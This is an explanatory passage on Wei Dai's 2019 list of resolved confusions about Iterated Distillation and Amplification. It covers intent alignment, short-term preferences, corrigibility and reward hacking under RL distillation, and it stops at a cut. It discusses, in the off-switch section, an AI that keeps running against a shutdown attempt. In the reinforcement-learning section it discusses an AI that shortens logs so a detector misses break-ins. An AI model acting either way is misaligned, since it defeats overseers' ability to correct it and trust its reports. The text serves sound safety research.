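# Wei Dai's 2019 "List of resolved confusions about IDA"

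## What IDA is, why Dai wrote the list, and what Christiano means by "alignment"

Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) is a proposed way to train AI systems that are both very capable and safe. People can train an AI by judging its work, but only while they can still tell good work from bad. Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI in 2019, devised IDA in response to this problem. A person works with copies of the current AI, and that team trains the next one, an approach designed to make the judge more capable as the AI improves.

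Christiano explained the plan in blog posts and long comment threads, and readers regularly misunderstood it. Wei Dai, one of the most persistent of those readers, published *List of resolved confusions about IDA* on the forum LessWrong on 30 September 2019. Its eleven short entries cover points that Dai or others had misread. Dai had long experience with this kind of discussion. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* starts with the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1994 and lists posts on LessWrong from 2009 on.

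### The training loop

Stuart Armstrong, a critic of the scheme, wrote it down compactly in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). Begin with a human H and a simple AI, A[0]. H takes on a task with many copies of A[0] as assistants, handing out pieces of the work and putting the results together. This is amplification, and the team is Amplify(H, A[0]). The team can do more than H or A[0] alone, but it is slow and expensive. So the next step, distillation, trains a new AI, A[1], to do quickly what the team does slowly. H then teams up with copies of A[1], and so on:

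A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works*, the human first rates actions without help, and those ratings train A[0]. From then on the human rates with help, so the overseer (whoever judges or demonstrates behaviour during training) is always the current team.

Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer whose first part Christiano reviewed, describes how a system's ability changes in each round. Amplification raises it from X to X + a, and distillation lowers it to X + a − d. The round is worth running only if a is larger than d, and distilling makes sense only if the new AI takes fewer resources to run than the team. The rounds need not be separate projects. Nguyen wrote that the whole process might take anything from seconds to millennia, but Christiano commented that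 the iteration should happen alongside ordinary training and take exactly as long.

An invented example shows where the power is meant to come from. A town asks whether to repair its old bridge or replace it, and H always splits a question into exactly three. In the first round H asks three copies of A[0] what each option would cost, how long each would last and where the traffic would go in the meantime. Four workers have contributed, H and the three copies, and distillation packs them into A[1]. In the second round H puts the same three questions to copies of A[1]. Each copy now answers roughly as a team of four would, so the question about cost gets, in effect, its own split into materials, labour and borrowing. The implied tree has 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 members. If T(n) is its size after n rounds, then T(0) = 1 and T(n) = 1 + 3T(n−1), which gives

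T(n) = 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ⁿ = (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/2

Five rounds make a tree of 364 nodes, ten rounds 88,573, and twenty more than five billion. Nobody ever assembles the whole tree, because H consults only three copies in each round. These figures assume that distillation loses nothing, which is optimistic.

Rohin Shah (2020), in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, described the target as the answer that an exponentially large tree of deliberating humans would reach. Shah wrote that it was an open question whether such a tree could do everything we might want from an AI. Sceptics think that some tasks require one person to hold a great deal of context, or to have flashes of insight that can't be divided among many people. Shah replied that a person in the tree may use a rule of thumb simply because it works, without being able to justify it, and that this might make such insights possible.

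The tree picture can also wrongly suggest that the copies H consults are like humans. One commenter under Dai's post had once expected the AI to be "basically human-level" after the first distillation, but later learned to expect something superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others. Issawiki notes that present-day machine learning systems are uneven in the same way. An argument for IDA therefore can't simply assume that the copies deserve the trust we would place in a large committee of sensible humans.

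### Safe at every round, and as good as the competition

Christiano's hope for safety resembles a proof by induction. If the first AI is safe, and both amplification and distillation preserve the property that makes it safe, then every later AI has that property too. Distillation can be trusted only when the team is smart enough relative to the AI it is training, so amplification has to keep producing such teams. Christiano liked this structure because it splits one hard problem into two that look easier, though he expected at least one of them to contain nearly all of the difficulty.

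Armstrong doubted that there is any such property to preserve. In his view, an AI is aligned for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter may be fine as long as it has no influence over who sends or receives messages, but it may not be fine once it has that influence. Armstrong agreed that some process could probably guarantee that A[n+1] behaves well on the tasks that A[n] attempts, T[n], using the courses of action open to A[n], P[n]. But IDA needs A[n+1] to behave well on its own tasks, T[n+1], with its own options, P[n+1], and a check on the old tasks doesn't guarantee that.

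The first commenter on *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* regretted that Ajeya Cotra's introduction to IDA, Armstrong's main source, doesn't mention corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's disposition to let people correct it. Each A[n] would try to help the user and keep the user in control, which may be easier to learn than a full set of human values and more forgiving of small errors. The commenter conceded that this advantage might be illusory. On this account, repeated amplification and distillation would have to preserve corrigibility rather than a full set of values. This doesn't fully answer Armstrong's objection, because a disposition to defer can also hold at one level of power and fail at the next.

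The second hope is competitiveness. A safe AI has to do tasks about as well and as cheaply as any unsafe alternative, because otherwise, as Nguyen explains, competition will push people towards the unsafe one. For Christiano, success meant models that match the best AI anyone is building, with IDA used whenever someone trains a deep learning system. Models that fell short of this might still help people in important ways, which he regarded as a partial success.

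Shah thought IDA could fall short because it imposes a particular structure on training, and the best methods may need a different one. In that case, developers could use IDA to train a question-answering system alongside the main system, which might not add much to the cost. Safety and competitiveness conflict here, because keeping the human closely involved and the AI weak makes IDA safer but leaves it unable to compete with a rival who does neither.

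### How the list came about

Dai read Christiano closely out of a worry, expressed in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Christiano's approach looked more promising than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety group, only because fewer people had publicly criticized it in detail. Dai estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion.

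The list takes about three minutes to read. Nine of the eleven headings are written like equations, using =, ≠ or ≈ (for example, "distill ≈ RL"). Each heading is followed by a few sentences and usually a link to the exchange that resolved the confusion. Dai included the links so that readers could judge for themselves, because Dai might still have been confused about a point without realising it. Dai also asked readers to add their own confusions, which prompted the remark about "basically human-level".

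Dai gave two reasons for writing the list. The first was that they kept losing track of the discussions and slipping back into misunderstandings that Christiano had already corrected. After reading one of his latest clarifications, Dai had a strong feeling that he had told them the same thing before, but could not remember when. The second reason came out of a conversation with Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong writer, about summarising old debates. Summarising a dispute is awkward for someone who took part in it, but listing the points on which the participants now agree is less awkward. Dai's objections to IDA hardly appear in the list because nobody had resolved them.

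*List of resolved confusions about IDA* did well for such a specialised post. It has 97 points and 18 comments on GreaterWrong (2019), an alternative site for reading LessWrong. LessWrong curated it (selected it for wider attention), and Ben Pace thanked Dai for rescuing conversations that would otherwise be "lost to history". Issue 67 of the Alignment Newsletter linked to it a week later, and Shah's review linked to it in January 2020. A comment linked to it as recently as February 2026.

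### "Alignment = intent alignment"

The first entry concerns the word "alignment". Christiano had started to use it for the top-level problem he was trying to solve, which was narrower than what other people meant by the word. He later settled on "intent alignment" as the formal term, but sometimes still shortened it to "alignment". A reader who doesn't know this will overestimate what IDA is meant to do.

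In April 2018, Christiano defined an AI A as aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best but may still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect or misjudge what H likes. More knowledge would make the assistant better but not more aligned, because "aligned" describes motives.

Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H really prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it wants "whatever H wants". Philosophers would call this wanting what H wants *de dicto*, as opposed to *de re*, which would mean wanting the oranges themselves.

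Christiano admitted that this definition was "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine, and one can't simply infer an AI's motives from the objective it was optimised for. For example, evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans aren't trying to maximise it. He thought "what H wants" was even less clear.

An AI that does something terrible by honest mistake is the hard case for the definition. Dai asked about mindcrime, in which an AI runs simulations detailed enough to be conscious and makes them suffer. He wanted to know whether alignment has failed if the AI doesn't notice that this is wrong. Christiano said it hasn't, because the AI is trying to do what its operator wants and has made a moral error. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is a different case, because it hides the plot knowing that people don't want this. Christiano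 accepted that an aligned AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and thought that any sensible definition would have this consequence.

He also listed some less exotic failures. An AI might give in to blackmail that its operators would on reflection have refused, make a binding bargain with a rival AI that the operators would come to regret, or accept a risk of extinction they would have thought far too high. Christiano counted none of these as alignment problems. Another participant, zhukeepa, had thought of them all as alignment failures, and expected a well-meaning AI to make something like one of these mistakes by default. Christiano answered that it doesn't take much wisdom to see that a permanent, binding deal is a big step and to check with someone first. That seems right for the bargain, but it is less convincing for a moral error that no human or machine has recognised.

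Dai objected in 2018 partly because readers could misunderstand Christiano's use of "alignment". Dai pointed to Arbital, a reference site on which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had defined AI alignment as, in effect, the whole research topic of building advanced AI that leads to good outcomes in the real world. Dai thought more people had met the word through MIRI than through Christiano. When Christiano wrote that many people favoured some approach to "alignment", those readers would assume the approach was meant to solve far more than he intended.

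The other part was about priorities. Christiano's definition treats some problems as matters of mere competence rather than "alignment", including helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Dai considered these problems crucial and urgent, and felt that even where the meaning was clear, using the word in Christiano's sense implied agreement with him about what mattered most. Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have cited the lesser urgency of the excluded problems as a reason for preferring his own definition.

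Christiano kept his definition of "alignment". Rob Bensinger of MIRI had suggested the word to him in a 2017 email thread as a replacement for "AI control", and Christiano understood it to cover the problem of getting an AI to act for the people who build it. A 2014 MIRI paper had called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which he took to be nearly what he meant. Dai disagreed, because if H is wrong about their own values and asks for something harmful, an AI that tries to oblige is aligned in Christiano's sense but is hardly pursuing a beneficial goal. Bensinger's own definition was somewhere in between. He thought alignment should at least ensure that a moral error by the developers doesn't automatically end in catastrophe. People at MIRI had used the word in more than one way, so its history doesn't settle the disagreement.

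The better argument for the narrow definition is that the wide one has no clear limit. If alignment means whatever makes AI turn out well, it includes most of AI ethics, and even physics research that might stop an AI from causing an accident with high-energy physics. Shah, commenting on Christiano's definition, added a practical argument: splitting the problem into motivation and competence isolates the most urgent part, motivation, because an AI that is trying to do what we want may blunder but seems much less likely to wipe us out. Dai agreed that the split was useful but denied that it separated urgent from less urgent work, and suggested calling the narrow problem "AI motivation". Christiano replied that most existing uses of "alignment" already fitted the narrow problem, so it should keep the name.

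Dai's 2019 entry reports how Christiano used "alignment" but does not take up this argument. Dai had not changed their mind, and in a later exchange argued that people should collectively return to the wider meaning and use a term like "AI x-safety" (safety from existential risk) where "alignment" was too likely to cause confusion. Christiano answered that the wide definition was "extremely bad" and that he had never realised anyone took it seriously.

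The longer term removes the ambiguity, at least for IDA, and the difference is large. Nguyen had written that IDA seeks an AI that "doesn't make catastrophic mistakes". Christiano commented beside that line that IDA is meant only to prevent *intentional* catastrophic actions. He added that people would have to guard against the mistakes by making a well-intentioned AI more competent or by keeping it away from jobs where a failure would be catastrophic.

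## Whose preferences count, and what corrigibility adds

An AI that tries to do what people want needs some idea of what they want, and people's answers depend on when and how they are asked. In 2019 Christiano usually wrote that the AI should serve the user's "short-term preferences". Seven entries in Dai's list concern that phrase or corrigibility. Most come from a September 2019 argument in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post about whether people with safe AI could gain as much influence as an unsafe AI.

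Dai doubted that an AI serving short-term preferences could keep up with a rival that plans far ahead. Christiano replied that he meant something more like making the user money through a company and then keeping the user in control of it and its profits, rather than a preference like "start a car company". Better still, he said, the AI could acquire influence that the user could later use for any purpose.

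Dai thought this sounded much broader than what Christiano had written before. Christiano's earlier posts described an approval-directed agent, which takes the action its user would most approve of, and an imitation learner, which takes the action the user would tell it to take. They also described a narrow value learner, which learns the user's smaller goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It doesn't pursue wildly different goals for the sake of the user's long-term values. Dai thought that Christiano, probably unintentionally, was using "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense when he argued that the AI would be safe and in a broad sense when he argued that it would be competitive.

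This would be a serious flaw, because the arguments for safety and competitiveness have to be about the same AI. An AI that books appointments is plausibly safe, and one that gathers power on someone's behalf is plausibly competitive, but IDA needs a single system that is both.

Christiano answered that the three designs were candidates for the distillation step, and that nobody should expect them to exceed the overseer's abilities. The AI people finally deploy learns from an even smarter AI, which knows as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are worth having. He also said that by "preferences" he usually meant preferences-on-reflection, roughly what a person would want after long, well-informed thought. He used "preferences-as-elicited" for what the person would say if asked today.

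He argued that his earlier writing made no sense on the other reading. People want to stay in control, but someone with a very capable AI may be unable to tell whether they are. In a comment on Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Dai had described how an argument from the internet, or from the person's own AI, might change their mind, and they might lose control without realising it. Asking such a person whether they feel in control would be little use.

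The word "narrow" also caused confusion. Christiano said he used it only for value learning and never to mean "short-term". Dai pointed to an old post on act-based agents in which Christiano seemed to use the two terms interchangeably, and Christiano agreed that he had used "narrow" there to mean what he now called "short-term". Dai's entry "short-term preferences ≠ narrow preferences" records the corrected usage.

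Dai was right about the wording. Christiano accepted that he might have equivocated elsewhere too, but said he would be surprised if this hid an important problem. His clarification means that both arguments are about the same AI. It also means that the case for safety has to rest on the AI understanding what someone would want on reflection, rather than on it having modest goals.

### Six senses of "short"

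Issa Rice, another reader of the thread, was still confused and listed six ways a preference could be short or long. Christiano went through them.

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Concerns the near future | Concerns the distant future | "Short-term" means short here |
| Acts or goals | The AI goes by a human's estimate of how good the next action is | The AI optimises the future towards some goal | "Short-term" means short here too |
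| Reflection | What the person wants now | What they would want after much more thought | "On reflection" means long here |
| Search | Limited, and misses interesting consequences | Finds those consequences | A separate matter of how good the AI is at optimising |
| *De dicto* or *de re* | Wanting whatever the person wants | Wanting the particular thing they want | A separate matter: an AI could optimise the same preferences in either sense |
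| Understanding | An unaided human can follow the reasons for an action | A human can evaluate the reasons with the help of AI assistants | Neither: he didn't use the terms this way |

Dai cared about how far the user must understand what the AI does. In one of Christiano's posts, the AI would correct only errors that the user could recognise. In another, the user judged proposals with help from other AIs, and so might approve a plan without really understanding it. Dai guessed that Christiano meant the second, because an AI that acts only on reasons a human can follow can't use a superhuman strategy. Christiano explained that the posts described different designs. He said that giving someone AI help might be a reasonable way to find out their preferences-on-reflection, but that this was a hypothesis and not what the term meant.

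Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected to the row on time horizon. People like the taste of junk food, and would still like it on reflection, but they avoid it because of what it does to them later. An AI that considered only their short-term preferences would conclude that they want junk food. Demski added that extending "short" from ten minutes to a hundred years wouldn't help, because the AI would still disregard people's preferences about anything after that.

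Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant preferences about what happens soon, which people base partly on the much later consequences. He had never thought of these preferences as ends in themselves. For example, someone who cares about their health has a short-term preference for a dinner without sweets. Christiano therefore considered the first two rows of Rice's list basically equivalent. When he wrote about short-term preferences, he was normally thinking of control, knowledge and resources.

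A commenter on Dai's list illustrated the idea with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move that its neural network suggests at first glance, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search. A reply put this more exactly. For a reasonable algorithm, the short-term preference-on-reflection is given by the true value of

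P(I win the game | I make this move)

Suppose the program can either take a knight or push a pawn. At first glance, it estimates a 70% chance of winning if it takes the knight and 55% if it pushes the pawn. A long search then finds a trap, and the estimates change to 30% and 60%, so the program now prefers to push the pawn. Both preferences are about the next move, but the second takes the rest of the game into account. This is also why Christiano thought the difference between short and long mattered little for an AI that could estimate preferences-on-reflection perfectly. The difference matters when the AI's estimates are wrong.

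The analogy favours Christiano, because chess has a fixed goal, so there is a true probability to find. He acknowledged that nobody has a ground-truth definition of a person's "actual" preferences. He thought reflection might even make someone selfish and opposed to what they value today, and that any particular procedure for reflecting could go wrong. But he still considered some idealised process of reflection the best mechanism we can hope for, since any better idea could become part of the process. For him, the important property of "actual preferences" was that he would prefer an AI that satisfied his to any other kind of AI. That is nearly true by definition, and it gives no way to test whether a given AI has identified them correctly.

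Dai writes in the list that "preferences" usually means "actual" preferences. One commenter found it odd that the idealistic goal has the plain name, while the common failure, an AI that goes by what people say now, needs a longer and more confusing one.

The term "act-based agent" changed in a similar way. Christiano first used it for the three designs, and Dai understood it as a simple kind of AI that tries to act as a human would. Part of the appeal was that such an AI could work with only a crude understanding of people, since it takes very little to guess that users wouldn't approve of being killed. By 2019, according to Dai, most people meant an AI designed to satisfy someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection, although this "no longer seems particularly 'act-based'". The idea has remained in use even though some people have lost confidence in IDA. *"Act-based approval-directed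 agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats it as a separate foundation of Christiano's programme. The post describes AIs that wouldn't lie to their supervisors because the supervisors wouldn't want them to, but cautions that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

### The off switch

Once Dai understood what Christiano meant by preferences, they had a new worry about corrigibility. MIRI, in a definition that Dai quoted in the thread, called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist one. In more detail, the AI must

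- tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Christiano used the word "corrigible" in "the broadest possible sense" in *Corrigibility* (2017). His corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes. It keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify their preferences, and helps them acquire resources and remain in control of them. He thought an act-based agent would do all this without any special machinery, as long as people wanted it to. It would turn off when the overseer pressed the off button because the overseer would prefer that.

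Suppose an AI is moving a company's accounts to a new system overnight. The user sees a balance of zero, thinks the money has gone, and presses the off switch. The AI believes that the money is safe and that the user, on reflection, would want it to finish. An AI that is corrigible in MIRI's sense stops, and the accounts may be in a mess by morning. An AI that follows only what the user would, on reflection, want done with the accounts keeps working, even if it is wrong about the money.

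Dai raised the general form of this case with Christiano. If the AI thinks, correctly or not, that the user truly prefers that it keep running, it will resist the user's physical attempts to shut it down. Dai suggested that this surely isn't what MIRI meant by corrigibility.

Christiano replied that "corrigible" didn't mean "satisfying my short-term preferences-on-reflection". Wanting a corrigible AI is one of those preferences. In the accounts example, the AI should also consider whether the user, on reflection, would want an AI that ignores the switch whenever it thinks it knows better. Because the AI might be wrong, most people would presumably say no, and an AI that understood this would stop.

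But Christiano did not say that an act-based agent must be corrigible. Whether it is depends on our preferences-on-reflection, which might not favour corrigibility. He said we might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where we wouldn't prefer it on reflection. He also said that if a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people decided not to be corrigible, we should expect it to be right on average. This puzzled Rice, since the point of reflection is that it changes people's minds, and the current user might well be unhappy with the result. A more basic problem is that people want an off switch mainly in case the AI is not well calibrated, and then its own judgement shouldn't decide whether the switch works.

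Dai's entry "corrigibility ≠ based on short-term preferences" distinguishes the two ideas. An AI is corrigible to someone, roughly, if it lets that person modify it. Basing the AI on that person's short-term preferences is one way to make it corrigible.

Hubinger's phrase "act-based corrigibility", from August 2019, mixes the two up again. He was looking for a property that would make a model safe and that an overseer could verify by examining how the model works, because nobody can test its behaviour on every possible input. One candidate was an agent that respects our short-term preferences, including those about how people should modify it. Dai asked whether "act-based corrigibility" meant this method or the kind of corrigibility it produces, and Hubinger later said in a chat that it meant both. He, Dai and Demski could not think of better terms, so Dai recommended spelling out the intended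 meaning. Dai later admitted that Hubinger's usage seemed more and more reasonable as Dai got used to it. Dai called this a case of the illusion of transparency, in which a phrase seems clear to people who already know what it means.

Hubinger also considered indifference corrigibility, in which the AI is indifferent to whether people modify it or shut it down. Such an AI wouldn't need to work out what the user would want on reflection before letting people shut it down. But it might search for a policy to follow and find one that isn't indifferent, so the overseer would have to check that the policy is indifferent too.

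### Why learning to be corrigible isn't enough

Christiano was optimistic partly because he thought corrigibility was easy to learn. In *Corrigibility* he argued that an AI doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Smarter AIs should find this easier to predict. Even an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences should know that the overseer wants it to understand them better. Christiano therefore described a "broad basin of attraction", in which an AI that starts close enough should correct its own errors and build successors that are even more corrigible, so nobody has to specify human values exactly at the start.

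Yudkowsky had doubts about relying on corrigibility, because an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, and then behave in extreme ways when it reconsidered the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI reasoned, rather than be an explicit principle that the AI consulted and could later reinterpret. He conceded that learned corrigibility is no protection if the learning itself is unreliable, for example in situations unlike those in training.

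In the 2019 thread, Christiano hoped that if corrigibility was easy to learn, the AI would either behave corrigibly or do something we would consider even better on reflection. He reasoned that otherwise it would be making a predictable mistake about our preferences-on-reflection, which an AI smart enough to follow the argument might avoid.

Dai replied that this needs two more assumptions. The first is that the AI learns how the person would reflect. It could know that the user wants a corrigible AI today, but get the reflection wrong and conclude that the user would eventually change their mind. The second is that the AI starts from the right person, in their actual state of mind. It might model the user's present state of mind incorrectly, or take its preferences from someone else, such as a user in an alien simulation. Dai didn't think these assumptions were obviously true, and wasn't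 sure that anyone had defended or even stated them.

The basin of attraction doesn't remove this problem. An AI that begins with the wrong person may try to improve its idea of what that person wants. Hubinger saw a similar danger in designs where the AI's goal "points" to information about what its trainers want, because a slight error in the pointing can leave the AI with the wrong goal. He hoped that pointing only at short-term preferences would help, if the AI trusted people's beliefs about those preferences more than its own. That trust would give the AI a reason to accept correction, but only from the people it had identified.

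Christiano agreed with Dai that the AI still needs to be trying to do the right thing, even though we have no clear definition of "the right thing". He thought this was "the main way that you are going to fail". Dai accordingly warns in his entry that an act-based agent may be incorrigible even after learning that its user wants corrigibility. He later added that if the user's actual preferences don't include corrigibility, they presumably include something better, but this is reassuring only if the AI has worked out those preferences correctly.

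### Corrigible to whom?

So far "the user" has stood for whoever uses the AI, trains it and has the preferences it serves. Christiano noted that "corrigible" always means corrigible by someone, such as a particular human, even if nobody says who. Under the entry "corrigible to the user? ≈ no", Dai pointed out that in practice an AI trained with IDA would try to satisfy a combination of preferences from the end user, the developer or overseer, and even law enforcement or other government agencies. Dai thought this made "corrigible to the user" very misleading, because the AI probably wouldn't let the user modify most aspects of it or be "in control" of it.

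Christiano imagined the overseer as an engineer at a company such as Google, and the end user as an ordinary person using the company's website. The overseer trains a question-answering system and asks it what an agent should do to be corrigible to its customer, say Alice. The agent then acts on the answer, so Alice gets a corrigible agent only if the overseer wants her to have one. Christiano expected the result to be imperfect because the engineers' motives are imperfect, much as with other technologies.

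One commenter asked him what would happen if Alice wanted the AI's source code, or instructions for hacking into a bank. The AI would presumably refuse, and it certainly wouldn't let her reprogram it or halt it for everyone else. The commenter wondered why anyone would call this "corrigible", and suggested "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead.

Sometimes an AI can't be corrigible to any of its users. In the comments on *Corrigibility*, two people discussed a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. It can't be corrigible to either party, because that party could then use it to break the agreement. One commenter imagined making it corrigible to a judiciary instead, but said that constructing the judiciary would raise the same questions.

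## Training by reinforcement and the flaw it can exploit

Two of Dai's entries concern distillation. Under "distill ≈ RL", Dai notes that summaries of IDA often describe this step as supervised learning, while Christiano and others working on IDA usually mean reinforcement learning (RL). Under "outer alignment problem exists? = yes", Dai adds that RL brings an outer alignment problem, in which the training signal itself can reward behaviour nobody wants. Earlier writing on IDA, including Christiano's work on designing rewards, had neglected to describe this problem.

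### Two ways to distil

In supervised learning, the new AI copies its overseer. Write M for the model in training, Amp(M) for the team that a human forms with copies of M, and x for a question. Hubinger described training as adjusting M to minimise

L = E[ ‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖ ]

which is the average distance between M's answer and the team's. In RL, the team doesn't have to demonstrate anything. M proposes an answer, the team rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the question is whether to replace a town's bridge, a supervised model learns to write the report that the team would have written. A model trained by RL can get full marks for a report unlike anything the team would have written, as long as the team likes it.

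Dai asked what RL would add. People generally use it because they have nobody to demonstrate the task, because rating takes less effort than demonstrating, or because they want the AI to outdo its demonstrators. None of these reasons seemed to apply to IDA, where the team can already demonstrate answers as good as those M should learn to give. Christiano replied that the point was to be competitive. He didn't see how supervised learning could be competitive unless RL turned out to add no value, in which case nobody would need to worry about RL.

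Dai later found a fuller explanation in Christiano's *Against mimicry*. A machine can be superhuman in many respects and still be unable to match people in others, so it can't copy them exactly. A robot that can't stack blocks the way its trainer does might instead copy something the trainer does only 5% of the time. The problem gets worse in IDA, because each round strengthens the team until M no longer has the capacity to copy it. M's closest imitation may then be a bad answer, such as a page of symbols that looks like the team's proof when M can't follow the proof itself. Dai suggested that the team could simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child, and back off whenever M stopped learning. Dai got no reply on this point.

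Ratings are expensive because a team has to produce them. Christiano said that if the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model, developers should consult it less than a tenth as often as they run the model. Suppose M makes 1,000 attempts at a cost of 1 each. Rating all of them adds 10,000 to the cost, rating one in ten adds 1,000, and rating one in a hundred adds 100. M would then have to learn from many attempts and few ratings, which Christiano called semi-supervised RL. He added that even a tenfold slowdown might be a smaller loss than giving up RL.

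Dai wasn't sure that this would be competitive either. A model trained on a simple reward can learn to predict it accurately and compare many possible actions. With a resource-intensive overseer, the model would have to predict something much more complicated, so it could compare fewer actions in the same time.

One commenter on the list doubted that "distill ≈ RL" was accurate, because Christiano had written of combining imitation with RL. The commenter also quoted *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), with which Christiano had no major disagreements. The FAQ describes distillation as a mixture of imitation, semi-supervised RL and robustness techniques, such as red teams that construct situations in which the AI has an incentive to misbehave. Imitation is mainly for "getting this new agent off the ground". Most of the alignment guarantee comes from semi-supervised RL, in which the team trains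 the AI on a wide range of tasks and has it answer questions about its own thinking. The commenter was right that imitation is part of the plan, but the plan's safety still depends mostly on the ratings.

### An attack that nobody plans

Christiano had already considered reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward by exploiting a fault in the reward rather than by doing the task. He hoped the overseer would be smarter than the AI and have some access to its thoughts. The overseer could then watch the AI choose an attack and prepare for that particular attack.

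Dai objected that there might be no attacker to watch. Their alternative goes like this:

1. The overseer's judgement contains an error, so some outputs get better ratings than they deserve.
2. M happens to produce one of these outputs while thinking about something unrelated.
3. The overseer rates it highly.
4. Training strengthens the line of thought that led to it.
5. After many repetitions, M exploits the error regularly without ever having tried to fool anyone.

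An overseer who inspects M's reasoning won't find a plan to exploit the flaw, because the pressure towards the exploit comes from the training process. Dai therefore tentatively classed this as an outer alignment problem.

Christiano and Dai discussed an AI that defends a computer network. The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates how it could go wrong. The overseer gives M one point for each day a detector reports no break-in. M tries three policies for 100 days each.

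| Policy | Days with a break-in | Days with a reported break-in | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 30 | 29 | 71 |
| Replace weak passwords | 10 | 9 | 91 |
| Shorten the logs to save disk space | 30 | 1 | 99 |

The detector happened to rely on the log lines that M deleted. The third policy protects nobody, but it gets the most points, so training favours it. Dai pointed out that a person with an imperfect detector could make the same mistake by trying many measures and repeating the one that seemed to work.

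The overseer here needs what Christiano calls informed oversight, the ability to work out everything the AI knows about how good an action is. If M has learned that short logs stop the detector from working, an informed overseer knows this too and can rate the policy lower. But M may have learned only that short logs go with high rewards, in which case the overseer can't learn about the flaw from M.

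At first Dai didn't see why this was a hard problem, since the overseer could give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an AI that can never take them will lose to one that can. The overseer also can't sort actions into those it understands and those it doesn't, because almost any action has some consequences it understands and some it doesn't. He added that supervised learning would still need informed oversight for inner alignment (preventing a model from pursuing something other than what its training rewards), but not for outer alignment.

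### Hubinger's replies

Hubinger agreed that an attack from the training process was "definitely a real concern". He proposed that the overseer examine the model's history as well as the finished version. If an attack takes at least r training steps to develop, a team built from the model at the start could inspect the versions that followed and retrain from just before the problem began. Dai thought it odd that a slower attack should mean more versions to inspect. Hubinger said that a binary search would avoid checking them all and would take about ten checks for 1,000 versions. When Dai asked what "look for any attacks" would involve, Hubinger said that this was the hard part and still very open.

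He also argued that many natural attacks rely on something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, and that informed oversight would prevent those. Dai replied that ruling out one class of attack doesn't help much, because a strong argument would have to cover every class. Hubinger hoped to avoid having to list every class by having the overseer approve only models it could verify were being transparent.

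They disagreed most about the training process. Hubinger expected it to be much dumber than the model, and so a less dangerous opponent. Dai answered that a dumb process with enough computing power would eventually find every attack, and that IDA is supposed to take advantage of smarter training methods as people invent them. He added that the model and the overseer are also fairly dumb in the early rounds. Hubinger withdrew "dumb" and said he needed only to assume that training is slow and continuous, so that the amplified version of some earlier model can always oversee the current one. For the earliest models, humans would need tools that let them understand a simple model without an amplified model's help. Dai wasn't convinced that training would stay slow, because people can sometimes see where a series of small improvements is heading and jump straight to the end. A future training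 algorithm might also skip the intermediate steps.

Hubinger's remaining suggestion was to treat oversight as a constraint, a test that M must pass, instead of adding it to the reward. When Dai asked what would then provide the reward, it became clear that they had been discussing different designs. Hubinger had assumed that M learns its answers by copying the team, with a separate check on how M works inside. Dai thought Christiano and Ought wanted to use RL for the answers as well. Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting up difficult questions, had recently switched from having people break down tasks to having them break down the evaluation of experts' work. Shah's explanation of that switch had started the discussion.

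Dai was "a lot more optimistic" about Hubinger's version, because only the check could then be gamed. With RL for the answers, M could pass a perfect check and still exploit errors in how the team rates answers. Hubinger mostly agreed, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up supervised learning. He thought a separate check could still help reveal whether M was tricking the team, but he didn't favour making it a constraint. He thought transparency was hard enough to achieve that training should aim for it directly, and he expected many models to develop goals that gaming would help them achieve, even if training never encouraged gaming.

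In another exchange with Dai, Christiano suggested a different safeguard, which was to keep M close to an attempted imitation of the team so that RL can't move it far towards an exploit. He mainly argued that the team's weaknesses need fixing anyway, because a competitive AI will itself have to search through many actions for the one with the best rating. Dai thought this kind of search would be safer than RL, because an overseer can decide how many options to consider in each situation, whereas the designers of a training process must set its limits in advance. Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem by making the overseer harder to attack.

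### Showing the overseer less

One way to do this is to limit what the overseer sees. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), distinguished two kinds of overseer in Christiano's posts. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who reads as much of a task as they can in between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only small pieces of the task and passes the rest to other copies without looking at it.

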